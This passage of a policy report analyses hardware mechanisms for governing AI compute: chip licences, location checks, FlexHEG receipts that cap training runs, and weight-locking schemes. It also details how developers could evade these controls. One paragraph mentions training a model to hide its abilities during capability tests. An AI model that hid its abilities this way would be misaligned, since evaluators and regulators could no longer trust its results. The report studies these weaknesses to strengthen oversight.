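This is a share of the chip's transistors, although the paper presents it as a share of the area. The two can differ, because transistors in memory are usually packed more tightly than those in logic, and the blocks also need wiring to pass numbers and licences in and out. Even if the blocks' share of the area were twice their share of the transistors, they would occupy only 1% of the chip. Their area is therefore not a serious objection, but the design work might be, since Petrie concedes that the blocks would complicate the chip's layout and that a faulty block could stop a lawful user's chip.

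More blocks also mean more data to send and more licences to sign. If each of 10,000 blocks generates a 16-byte number, the chip sends 160 kilobytes at every renewal. Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes would fit a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks. For a million such 10,000-block chips on daily licences, the authority would have to sign 10 billion licences a day, or about 116,000 per second. If a quorum had to sign each licence, the number of signatures would be several times higher.

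Petrie also notes that operators of isolated data centres may not like sending these numbers out. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a chip with a hidden backdoor could use them to leak secrets. A cluster of 2,900 chips would send 464 megabytes per renewal. At one renewal a day, leaking a one-terabyte model would take almost six years, but the 32-byte key that decrypts the model would fit into the first two numbers.

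Petrie would mix several kinds of block on each chip, in case one has an unknown weakness. One variant replaces the random number with a block ID and a counter. In another, which uses no cryptography, the block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain the 50 that the block's random number selects. An attacker who saved 100 monthly licences would know at most 5,000 of the bits, and so about half of the 50 needed for the next licence. Guessing the other 25 would take up to 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

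That estimate looks too generous. If restarting the block produced a new number every second, the attacker could keep restarting it until a number required mostly known bits. Getting one with no more than 13 unknown bits would take about 35 minutes on average, and trying every combination of those bits would take another two and a quarter hours. The variant would need a limit on how often a block can issue a new number.

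Another weakness of the embedded design, according to Ansari, is that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Adding blocks also doesn't protect against a stolen signing key, because every block that trusts the key would accept a forged licence. Petrie suggests requiring a quorum of signers and using separate keys for separate batches of chips. The paper describes no prototype, so nobody has measured how well the blocks would resist an attack.

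| | Firmware version | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips | Existing chips with suitable security features | New designs only |
| Where the check happens | In the chip's firmware | In thousands of separate circuits |
| What prevents reuse | A rising serial number | A fresh random number |
| Licences stored in advance | Possible | Not possible, as the number doesn't exist yet |
| After a power cut | The chip uses its next stored licence | The owner has to contact the authority |

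### Why a quota per chip does not cap a training run

A licence limits how much a chip can be used, so it needs a unit of use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists candidates including time, energy, arithmetic operations, and data moved to memory or to other chips. Petrie chose clock cycles for the firmware version because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. Clock cycles are a poorer measure of computation, because the number of operations per cycle varies. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same licence would allow about twice as much arithmetic on 8-bit numbers.

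A licence could count FLOP instead. Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for this, but its makers intended them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware, so the counters would need protection from the chip's owner.

Even an accurate FLOP count on every chip would not limit the size of a training run. Take a run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.46 × 10^21 FLOP, so the run needs:

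10^25 ÷ (3.46 × 10^21) ≈ 2,900 chips

Now suppose each licence allows 10^21 FLOP. It lasts:

10^21 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Each chip uses up its first licence after 29 days and needs three renewals to finish, so the authority has three chances to ask what the chips are doing and refuse to renew the licences.

But if the developer spreads the run over 11,600 chips, four times as many, each chip performs only 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than one licence allows, so no chip needs a renewal. The run finishes in about 25 days, assuming that the larger cluster is just as efficient. The quota therefore gives the developer a reason to train faster by using more chips.

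Al Ramiah and colleagues write that licensing makes runs above a certain scale possible only with renewed, externally approved access. The example shows that this is wrong if each chip has its own quota. They recognise the problem when they discuss FLOP caps, warning that developers could split a run into pieces that each stay below the cap.

The authority could instead look at the total number of licences, which is 11,600 whether the run uses 2,900 chips with four licences each or 11,600 chips with one each. An authority that saw one company collect 11,600 licences in a month would know that the company could perform about 10^25 FLOP. It wouldn't know whether the company had trained one large model, trained a hundred small ones or answered customers' questions. Several companies could also pool their chips. To limit the run itself, the hardware would have to count the FLOP used to train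 a particular model across every chip that worked on it.

A quota per chip does limit how long any chip can work without the authority's consent. That limit is still useful against theft, and in an emergency when a government wants to stop every large cluster at once.

### How long a licence should last

If the authority decides to stop the 2,900-chip run, the chips continue until their current licences run out. In the worst case, it changes its mind just after renewing all of them.

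| Length of licence | Renewals during the 100-day run | Share of the run that the chips can still complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 287,100 | 1% |
| 7 days | 40,600 | 7% |
| 29 days | 8,700 | 29% |

With month-long licences, a developer could complete almost a third of a dangerous run after being refused renewal. Daily licences reduce this to 1% but require far more renewals, each of which could fail. If one renewal in 10,000 failed for some mundane reason and nobody fixed it before the old licence expired, the run would be interrupted about 29 times with daily licences, compared with about once with 29-day licences.

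The trade-off is hard to avoid because no valid licence arrives in either a refusal or an outage, so the chip cannot distinguish them. If the hospital's chips can work for a week after a storm cuts the connection to the authority, they can also work for a week after the authority refuses to renew their licences. Renewing early to build up a reserve lengthens both periods equally.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a lost connection or send the numbers by satellite or on a storage device. That seems a reasonable compromise for a company training a large model, because such a company has engineers on hand at all hours. A month-long licence would add little risk for a hospital that runs one finished model on sixteen chips. The authority can set a different length for each owner, and could shorten everyone's licences if it became more worried.

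In the firmware version, the number of unused fuse bits on a chip limits how short the licences can be. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of these bits. If each licence burns one, a chip with 60 spare bits can accept one licence a month for five years. Daily licences over the same period would need about 1,800 bits.

In both designs, the chip also loses its remaining allowance when it loses power, because otherwise an owner might restore an old, higher value from memory. An owner who restarts a chip three days into a monthly licence would lose the other 27 days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a counter that could avoid this. The chip would save its running total to permanent memory once an hour, and a small capacitor would hold enough charge to save it once more when the power failed. That memory would need protection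 from the owner, who could gain a great deal by altering it.

When the embedded design restarts after a power cut, its blocks generate new random numbers, so earlier licences no longer work and the hospital's model stays off until the authority issues a new one. The firmware version can load a licence that the owner stored beforehand. But an owner who expected to be refused a licence could stockpile them to keep the chips running, so Petrie proposes that regulators require attestation that previous licences have been used before issuing more.

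An expired licence could also block only some of the chip's functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests allowing a basic set of safe actions even without a licence. The hospital could then keep its model running through an outage, if running a small, finished model counted as safe. This would be harder to enforce, because the hardware would have to recognise which actions were allowed.

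### Making renewal depend on location

An authority could refuse to renew a chip's licence unless a check shows that the chip is in a permitted country. This would make smuggled chips less useful. Bills in the US Congress that would require location checks have the same purpose.

The most common proposal is to measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with its private key. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,500 km, so the chip is at most 750 km from the landmark.

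Suppose a company says that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, but it has moved them to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. A signal from a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 17 milliseconds to reach the chips and return, however good the connection. A faster reply would therefore rule out Shenzhen, but a slower one would not prove that the chips are in China, since the local network may be congested or the chip may have taken too long to sign.

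To locate a chip more precisely, researchers combine the delays from several landmarks and convert each delay into a likely distance, based on how the internet usually behaves in that region. These estimates are easier to fool than the limit set by the speed of light. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that an attacker could rent a private fibre-optic line that avoids the internet's indirect routes, and the quicker replies would make the chip look closer than it is. An attacker could also target the landmarks' clocks, or extract a chip's private key and leave it on another device in the permitted country. Adding landmarks helps against the first two attacks but not the third.

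Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to pass through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. It also reports that researchers have already demonstrated location checks by signal delay on H100s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with the value of the chips.

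An owner can carry a licence into an isolated data centre on a drive, but a location check needs a live connection because it times the chip's reply. The owners with the best security would therefore have to connect their chips to an outside network or let inspectors in.

A location check at renewal also can't show where the chip will go next. In the embedded design, though, the chip loses its allowance whenever it loses power. Shipping it to another country means unplugging it, so it arrives with no allowance and needs a new licence, and a new location check, before it will work. With the firmware version, a smuggler could send a few stored licences with the chip.

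### Licences that chip companies have sold

Intel used a similar mechanism commercially in its On Demand programme. It sold server processors with some features switched off, and customers paid for a licence to activate them. Both *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the programme as a working precedent.

Intel no longer seems to offer the programme. TechSpot reports that its public repository was archived on 10 November 2025, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, Intel also removed most of the documents from its website. The evidence is these changes rather than an announcement by Intel.

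Intel's documentation for the programme (2022) describes ordinary server processors with a permanent ID number, a counter that rises for as long as the processor has power, and further counters for the use of each feature. The processor could also attest to the state of its licences and counters. One of the features Intel sold through the programme was SGX, the protected area that the Mithril demonstration used.

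Customers objected that Intel was charging them to switch on circuits they had already paid for. Tom's Hardware doubts that the programme ever became popular. An AI chip that needs a regulator's permission would probably annoy its buyers more, because the licence would cover the whole chip and bring them no discount.

Nvidia licenses the software that lets several virtual machines (simulated computers running on one physical machine) share a GPU. For AI work, Nvidia currently lets a virtual machine run at full speed without a licence for 20 minutes after it starts. Its computing performance then drops to an idle level until it obtains one. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* says that on unlicensed virtual desktops, the picture slows to three frames per second and programs can no longer use the GPU for general computation.

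Nvidia's licensing system for shared GPUs is close to an operating licence in its effects, but the check runs in software and covers the virtual machines on a GPU, not the GPU itself. Nvidia's customers are mostly companies that want support and could face a lawsuit if they cheated. The system shows that businesses will put up with automatic licence checks on their GPUs, but not whether such checks would stop a government or a smuggler with physical possession of the chip.

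Nvidia has also had to choose a licence length. By default, a licensed machine continues at full speed for seven days after losing contact with Nvidia's cloud licence server. This protects customers during an outage, but Nvidia (2025) warns that a machine that shuts down improperly also keeps its licence for those seven days, so a company that constantly creates and discards test machines can run out of licences for its other machines. Nvidia advises shortening the period, which presumably also leaves the customer less time to repair a failed connection.

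## Tying permission to a particular training run or model

The quotas in the previous section could not cap a training run, because each chip counted only its own work and a developer could spread the run over more chips. To limit the run itself, the hardware must identify which computations went into the same model. One chip's activity gives little evidence of this, since a chip spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers whether it is training a model or running a finished one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore concentrates on how data moves between chips.

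### How FlexHEG would control a chip

Petrie and Aarne build on the FlexHEG design by Petrie and colleagues, in which a secure processor and the AI chip share a sealed enclosure. In their most robust version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through an interlock, a component that the secure processor controls. This lets the secure processor block a step that breaks a rule and rely less on data the AI chip supplies about itself.

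The interlock's position determines how much data it can monitor and how fast it must work. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB per second with its own memory, 900 GB with neighbouring GPUs and 128 GB with the wider network. For a version that outside companies could add to existing designs, Petrie and Aarne favour placing the interlock on the network connection, by replacing or reprogramming the network card that links the GPUs to the rest of the data centre. But in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 GPUs communicate directly without using a network card. An interlock on the card could monitor traffic between racks but not inside them, so it would have to treat each rack as one large chip or read the GPUs' memory separately.

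The secure processors also encrypt the links between chips. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will send data to which others. Each secure processor generates a random session key and encrypts it for each permitted recipient with that recipient's public key. It then encrypts everything it sends with the session key, so a chip not on the list receives only scrambled data. The public keys can come from a table stored on the device or from an outside authority, which can prevent a cluster from forming by withholding them.

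Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all 900 GB per second would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. The real figure may be higher, since encryption between GPUs caused most of the training slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured.

The rules are part of the secure processor's firmware, which accepts an update only if a quorum has signed it. To stop owners from ignoring updates, each chip would need a periodic licence that specifies the oldest permitted version of the rules.

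### One training run from start to finish

Petrie and Aarne describe how the chips would keep a running total:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each secure processor gives itself a new session ID and sets its FLOP counter to zero.
2. While the AI chip works, the secure processor counts its FLOP.
3. When the chip sends a result to another chip, the secure processor attaches its log as a receipt. The log lists every chip that could have contributed to the result, with a FLOP count for each.
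4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Petrie and colleagues turn this record into a lock by having the secure processor add up the log before it lets a chip combine any results or continue work on them. If the operation would take the total over the ceiling, the processor blocks it. An authority could give trusted developers a signed licence for a higher ceiling.

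Suppose the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP, or 10 units of 10^24 FLOP each. A developer trains a base model on cluster A, using 4 units. It then copies the model to two other clusters, training one copy on computer code on cluster B, using 3 units, and the other on medical text on cluster C, using 2. Finally, it merges the two versions on cluster D by averaging their weights. For simplicity, each cluster has a single entry in the log, and the averaging takes negligible computation.

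| Result | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Coding version | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Medical version | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Merged model | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The separate entries in the receipts show that both versions include the same 4 units from A. Cluster D counts those units once and gets a total of 9, so its secure processors allow the merge. If the developer then tries to train the merged model for another 2 units, the processors stop it after 1. If each receipt contained only a total, cluster D would add 7 and 6 to get 13, and the processors would wrongly block the merge.

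Keeping the higher count also works when chips send results back and forth. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only single totals, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries let it find its own 2,000 in the log and get the correct total of 3,000.

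Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log would be 81 kilobytes for a run on 2,900 chips and about 28 megabytes for a run on a million. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips send each other, but chips may divide those gigabytes among many messages. On a network card that carries 100 GB per second, the 28-megabyte log would add about 0.3 milliseconds to every message. A million-chip cluster would probably need another of their suggestions, in which some chips summarise the counts for a whole group.

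A chip receives another chip's count only when a message arrives, so the total is always slightly out of date. If 2,900 chips exchange results every ten seconds, they perform about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP between exchanges, roughly a millionth of the ceiling. A checkpoint saved to disk would also carry a signed log, so the count would continue when the developer resumed the run.

The log counts everything that could have influenced a result. If a chip spent a month on weather simulations and then joined a training run without restarting, that month would count towards the model. The log can also miss relevant work. Petrie and Aarne mention chips that generate synthetic examples of reasoning for a model to learn from. If such a chip produces only failed attempts and sends none of them on, its computation never appears in the model's log.

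*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that the secure processors could reduce the full record to a signed statement that training a model used less than the permitted amount of computation. The developer would not have to show anyone the record itself, and a regulator could check the signature without learning the exact total or how the developer trained the model.

### Whether the count is true

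Petrie and Aarne suggest taking the FLOP count from the AI chip's own counters or the programs sent to it, or estimating it from the chip's power use. They also want a more general method, in which the developer declares each operation as it happens and the secure processor recalculates a random sample of the results.

They suggest a secure processor that can keep up with one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell GPU. It could then check about one operation in 192. If a developer falsified 1,000 operations of equal size, the chance that the processor checked none of them would be:

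(191 ÷ 192)^1,000 ≈ 0.5%

So even a small secure processor could detect widespread falsification, but it must choose its sample unpredictably and read the actual contents of the GPU's memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker might fake memory readings that pass through several other components before reaching a network card.

The declarations would also support rules about how a developer trained a model, but such rules need much more data than FLOP counts, which are among the few measurements that fit into a small log. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each chip would produce 10 kilobytes of declarations per second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte per second. No single secure processor could store that for long, so the processors would have to divide the analysis between them.

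Developers could make the check easier by declaring the whole job in advance, but for many current models they cannot list every step. These models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer sends a word fragment to only a few of its many sub-networks, and the choice of sub-networks depends on the data.

Another weakness is that each secure processor trusts receipts from all the others. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker who compromised one secure processor could forge messages from every chip that had shared a session key with it. As a safeguard, they suggest having each chip occasionally sign with its private key. But an attacker who had also extracted the compromised chip's private key could still sign false receipts in that chip's name.

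A developer could use such a chip to get around the ceiling. It would stop the run just below the ceiling, send the weights through the compromised chip, and attach a receipt that showed almost no computation. The other chips would accept the receipt and continue counting from near zero. One compromised chip might be enough, whereas defeating an operating licence would require attacking every chip in the cluster. Petrie and colleagues want secure processors to be able to set a model's random starting weights. This could help, because the other chips could then reject any weights that arrived from elsewhere with a suspiciously low count.

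### Computation hidden in training data

A developer might also avoid the ceiling without breaking any hardware. All training runs take in outside data, which could contain the results of earlier computation. Most simply, the developer could label a checkpoint from another run as training data. The designers acknowledge this problem, and Petrie and Aarne suggest two remedies.

An auditor could inspect the data beforehand, confirm that humans produced it, and sign its hash. The secure processor would record the hash of everything that entered the cluster, and someone would later compare those hashes with the signed ones. Auditors could check a random sample of each dataset. This would easily expose a checkpoint disguised as data, because a file of weights looks nothing like a collection of books.

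It would be much harder to apply to text generated by another model. Developers often train on such text deliberately, and text collected from the web also contains some. If the model that generated the text took 10^26 FLOP to train, a strict log would add all of that computation to the new model's total, even if the new model was trained on only a few pages of it. If the log ignored AI-generated text, a developer could distil a large model into a smaller one without adding the large model's computation to the total. The rules would need a threshold between these extremes, but Petrie and Aarne propose only allowing small amounts of unexplained data and keeping a tally of them.

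The other remedy is to delay the use of outside data. A developer would publish a hash of the data, perhaps on a public blockchain, and wait for months before using it. Petrie and Aarne imagine a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay. To reach 10^27, a developer would have to link ten runs. They put the total delay at 30 months, but ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so it would be 27 months plus the time for training. The delay would be tolerable for a fixed collection of books but unworkable for a model that learns by interacting with people or outside software, since it needs each reply before it can continue.

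### Rules that require an evaluation

The amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so Petrie and colleagues also propose letting the rules depend on tests of the model. When a run reached a set number of FLOP, the secure processors would pause it until the chips had run an automated test for dangerous capabilities. If the test found none, training would continue. Otherwise the developer would first have to run further tests or add safety measures.

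A large finished model would also need a receipt for the required tests before it could run on these chips. The receipt would identify the model by the hash of its weights. If the hospital retrained its model on its own patients' records, the hash would change and the model would need a new receipt. A large model trained on ordinary chips would have no receipt, so it could run only on ordinary chips.

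If the test is public, a developer can train the model to pass it. Petrie and colleagues therefore describe a way to keep it secret. The evaluator and the developer first confirm that the program on a secure processor will run the test and release only the result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". The evaluator then encrypts the test and the developer encrypts the model so that only that processor can decrypt them. This hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator.

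Secrecy doesn't prevent a developer from training a model to hide its abilities whenever it seems to be facing a test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls this a very difficult open problem. Secure processors might be able to show that no such training took place, but this would be hard without revealing how the developer trained the model. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of evaluations is still at an early stage, so a test may not measure the right thing even if the model isn't hiding its abilities.

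David "davidad" Dalrymple originally imagined chips that would apply all the rules automatically and report nothing to anyone. In 2025 he and his co-authors judged this probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot observe a user's intentions, and many safety properties lack definitions precise enough for it to check. Dalrymple and his co-authors now expect that authorities would need some information from chip owners and would have to inspect the chips occasionally.

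A person could make the decision instead. In another of Petrie and colleagues' proposals, the secure processors would keep the weights on the cluster until a regulator signed a message confirming that it had received the test results. The chips would only have to check a signature, as with an operating licence. The mechanism could also require the regulator's approval, but waiting for approval would slow down training if regulators took weeks to reply.

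### Exempting small clusters

Developers would have to describe all their work in a form that the secure processors could analyse, which would be a heavy burden for someone who wants to use a few chips. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest exempting small clusters, using a mechanism called "fixed set" that Kulp and colleagues proposed at RAND.

By default, each chip would communicate with others only very slowly. To use several chips together, an owner would request that they form a cluster. The chips would agree on a list of members and check that their combined speed was below a limit. They could then exchange data at full speed within the cluster, but traffic to anything outside it would remain slow. The hospital could run its model on sixteen chips this way without producing any receipts.

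Petrie and colleagues would set the maximum size of exempt clusters low enough that nobody could combine them to complete a dangerous training run. They recommend a wide margin, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Alternatively, the limit could match the largest cluster that people can build from ordinary chips, since a stricter limit would achieve little. That limit might be very high, because so many unrestricted chips are already in data centres.

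Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of bandwidth limit especially promising. Their example is 128 chips with fast connections to each other and just enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text. Inspectors could enforce the limit by controlling the cables and network equipment, without seeing any of the developer's code.

Suppose each of the 128 chips produces 1,500 word fragments per second, at about four bytes each. The cluster then needs to send:

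128 × 1,500 × 4 bytes ≈ 0.8 megabytes per second

An authority could therefore cap outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte per second. At the speeds assumed earlier, one cluster performs about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would need 23 such clusters to finish in that time.

In ordinary training, those clusters would have to share their corrections to the weights after every step, perhaps every ten seconds. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per correction, each exchange would be 200 gigabytes. Under the cap of 1 megabyte per second, each exchange would take 2.3 days, making ordinary training across the clusters impossible.

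Other training methods need far less bandwidth. Each cluster can train its own copy of the model for thousands of steps, then send only the accumulated change. If the developer compressed this change to half a byte per weight, each exchange would be 50 GB and take about 14 hours. The clusters could then synchronise about 170 times in 100 days, or 85 times if the cap covered incoming and outgoing data together. The model would also fit in each cluster's memory, because training typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, and 128 chips with 80 GB each have enough for about 640 billion weights.

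With only 170 exchanges, the resulting model might be much worse than one trained normally. But the cap no longer prevents the run, and a developer determined to break a treaty might accept a less efficient one. Scher and Thiergart expect cheating to take this highly distributed form, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The same methods also weaken Petrie and Aarne's suggestion that delaying outside data by a few seconds might be enough to stop a developer from secretly combining several runs. Such a delay could plausibly work if the runs need to communicate at every step, but it hardly matters when an exchange takes 14 hours.

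Receipts don't have this problem. If the 23 clusters had to attach receipts to everything they sent, each would learn from the first exchange how much computation the others had done, however slowly the data moved. The exemption is therefore the weak point, and an authority worried about distributed training would have to set the limit very low or require receipts from small clusters too.

Receipts can still miss systems whose parts hardly communicate during training. Petrie and colleagues raise this problem for mixtures of experts, which they describe as several separate networks, each trained on a different kind of input. The chips training one network could not easily detect the others. That description doesn't fit models such as DeepSeek-V3, in which the experts are inside each layer and data moves between them constantly, so receipts would connect them. A developer would have to train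 fully separate networks to exploit the gap, and Petrie and colleagues expect that using smaller networks would limit the system's intelligence.

### Recognising a workload from outside

An authority that cannot install secure processors might still try to tell what chips are doing from their power use, memory use and network traffic. In Petrie and Aarne's example, it would be looking for a developer that claims to use 80% of a data centre to serve customers and 20% for training, but is using all of it for one large training run.

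Ansari cites a figure of 95% accuracy for this kind of classification when the operator cooperates, but nobody had tested it against an operator who was trying to deceive it. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 jobs broke the rules, a classifier that was 95% accurate on both kinds of job would catch nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about 50 of the 990 lawful jobs. Roughly five out of every six alarms would be false, so a lock that responded to them automatically would stop many lawful jobs. An inspector could instead use the alarms to decide where to look, though the developer might have to reveal confidential work to prove its innocence.

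Deliberate evasion would probably reduce the classifier's accuracy. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer with a copy of the classifier could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed, though the adjustments might make the job less efficient, which would be a partial success for the authority. If the classifier were secret, a developer who feared exposure would have to guess what it measured. But Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep the method secret from a state, and an agreement between rival governments may require every party to see how the method works. The authority could also store the measurements and re-examine them years later with a better classifier.

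Scher and Thiergart also think that classifying jobs from outside measurements would be difficult against states. They are more hopeful if inspectors can temporarily see the developer's code, because the inspectors could then record what each known job looks like on that hardware. They also discuss "compute accounting", in which the developer declares every job and shows that too few chip-hours are left for a forbidden run. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted with the developer's secrets.

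### What exists so far

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work had begun on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts. It was to use open-source hardware and software and cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use, but gave no results. Measuring power is much simpler than controlling a chip's data or passing receipts between chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues still described FlexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules" in 2025, and recommended pursuing expiring licences and fixed-set limits separately in the meantime.

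Some companies are working on similar records in software. Petrie and Aarne describe systems from Mithril Security and EQTY Lab that use keys built into existing CPUs and GPUs to sign a record of the code and data that a developer loads for training. An auditor can use the record to check how the developer trained a model. A developer can still train another model without these systems, so they are not locks by themselves.

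Petrie and Aarne suggest combining such records with the firmware licences from the previous section. An authority would renew a chip's licence only once auditors had received a satisfactory record of what the chip had been doing. This would need no new hardware and would tie permission to particular training runs, though only after the fact. The scheme would be only as secure as the protections on today's chips.

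## Locks built into the neural network itself

A developer can also build the lock into the model's arithmetic, so that a copied file runs on any chip but gives bad answers unless the chip or the user supplies a secret. This needs much less special hardware than receipts do, and some versions need none. The developer can publish the altered weights, but anyone can then download them and try to undo the alteration for as long as they like without anyone noticing.

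### How a secret key changes the answers

*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) describes an early design of this kind, the Hardware Protected Neural Network. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. In a common type of network, it then replaces a negative sum with zero and passes the result to the next layer.

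The authorised chip holds a secret key, a string of zeros and ones, each assigned to one protected neuron. If the bit is 1, the chip reverses the sign of that neuron's sum before replacing negative sums with zero. The developer trains the network with these reversals, so the weights work properly only on a chip that makes the same ones.

Suppose a tiny network has two neurons, A and B, and subtracts A's result from B's. A positive answer means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". For a certain photo of a cat, A's sum is 2 and B's is −5. The developer trained the network with the key 0, 1, so an authorised chip reverses the sign of B's sum only.

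| Key bits for A and B | Result from A | Result from B | B − A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 (correct key) | 2 | 5 | 3 | Cat |
| 0, 0 (ordinary chip) | 2 | 0 | −2 | Dog |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Cat |

An ordinary chip reverses no neurons and mistakes the cat for a dog. The last key is also wrong, but it happens to give the right answer for this photo. This kind of lock therefore has to reverse enough important neurons that a wrong key makes most answers wrong.

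Chakraborty and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 73% to 80% without the key, depending on the network and dataset. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested the method independently in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* and got very different results for larger networks.

| Network and task | Key length | Accuracy with the correct key | Average accuracy with wrong keys |
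|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, handwritten digits | 32 bits | 98.1% | 27.6% |
| Two-layer network, handwritten digits | 128 bits | 98.1% | 7.5% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 32 bits | 99.0% | 86.7% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 128 bits | 99.0% | 16.4% |
| ResNet, small photos | 196 bits | 95.2% | 94.9% |
| Vision transformer, small photos | 196 bits | 98.9% | 98.0% |

The lock did almost nothing to the two larger networks. These networks have so many neurons that they can tolerate a couple of hundred wrong signs. Chakraborty and colleagues may have locked a larger share of the neurons, which would explain their much bigger losses.

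### Working out the key from a working chip

Li and colleagues also showed that a customer could recover the key. The attacker has the published weights and an authorised chip, but cannot read the key inside the chip. The attacker can infer the key bits by choosing inputs carefully and observing the chip's outputs. The attack recovered every bit in all 12 tests. The slowest took less than two hours on a workstation with one GPU, and none needed more than about 123,000 queries. Li and colleagues concluded that this lock, and every variant they could foresee, was insecure.

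Pasquini (2020) had found a similar weakness in a different network with a built-in key. *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks* describes experiments that recovered key bits with relatively little effort, given full access to the models.

Someone who knows the key no longer needs the authorised chip. Reversing the sign of a neuron's sum has the same effect as reversing the signs of all its weights and the constant it adds. An attacker can therefore make these changes once in the file, and the file will then run correctly on any chip.

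A thief who has the file but no working chip would find the lock harder to break. Chakraborty and colleagues report that it resisted attempts to repair the model by fine-tuning (further training). According to Li and colleagues, the original experiments showed that fine-tuning with a wrong key cost more than training a new model. So the lock may stop an outsider, but the hospital in the earlier example could break it using its own chips.

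### A lock designed for language models

The group that broke the Hardware Protected Neural Network later designed a replacement, *LLA*, for large language models, which are even harder to damage with random changes. *LLA* cites an experiment in which removing a quarter of the layers from a model with 13 billion weights made it only slightly worse. But a few positions in a language model carry unusually large values, and the model depends heavily on them. In another experiment, suppressing six of these outliers did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights.

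The designers therefore concentrate the lock on neurons that affect these outliers, all in a single layer. They first mix the neurons' values together, so that an attacker can't restore most of the model's ability by finding just a few critical neurons. Then they divide the values into groups of 16, choose a secret order for each group, and alter the next step's weights to match this order. An accelerator with the key rearranges the values correctly as it runs, but any other chip multiplies them by the wrong weights.

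Sixteen values can be arranged in about 2 × 10^13 ways. A lock on 2,048 neurons has 128 groups of 16 values, so nobody could try every combination. Its key is 7,168 bits long. The designers calculate that the lock adds less than 0.1% to the number of operations, but they ran their experiments on an ordinary workstation and did not measure this on a locked chip.

In tests on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, wrong keys made the models unusable at every key length, whereas the older method of reversing signs usually made them only slightly worse. Attacks that tried to work out the secret order put at most 86% of the protected neurons back in their correct positions when the lock covered 256 neurons, and at most 38% when it covered 8,192.

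These are the most encouraging results for this kind of lock, but each attack ran for no more than two hours on one GPU. A company or government that wanted the model could spend thousands of times as much. The designers also concede that an attacker with enough computing power could replace the whole locked layer by distillation. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models, the locked part of the layer has three grids of weights:

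3 × 4,096 × 11,520 ≈ 142 million weights

That is less than 2% of the model. An attacker could leave the other 98% unchanged and train only the replacement, using answers from a working chip as a guide. The designers did not test this attack, so its cost is unknown, but it would probably be far less than the cost of training the model.

### Soft locks that make copies slower or less accurate

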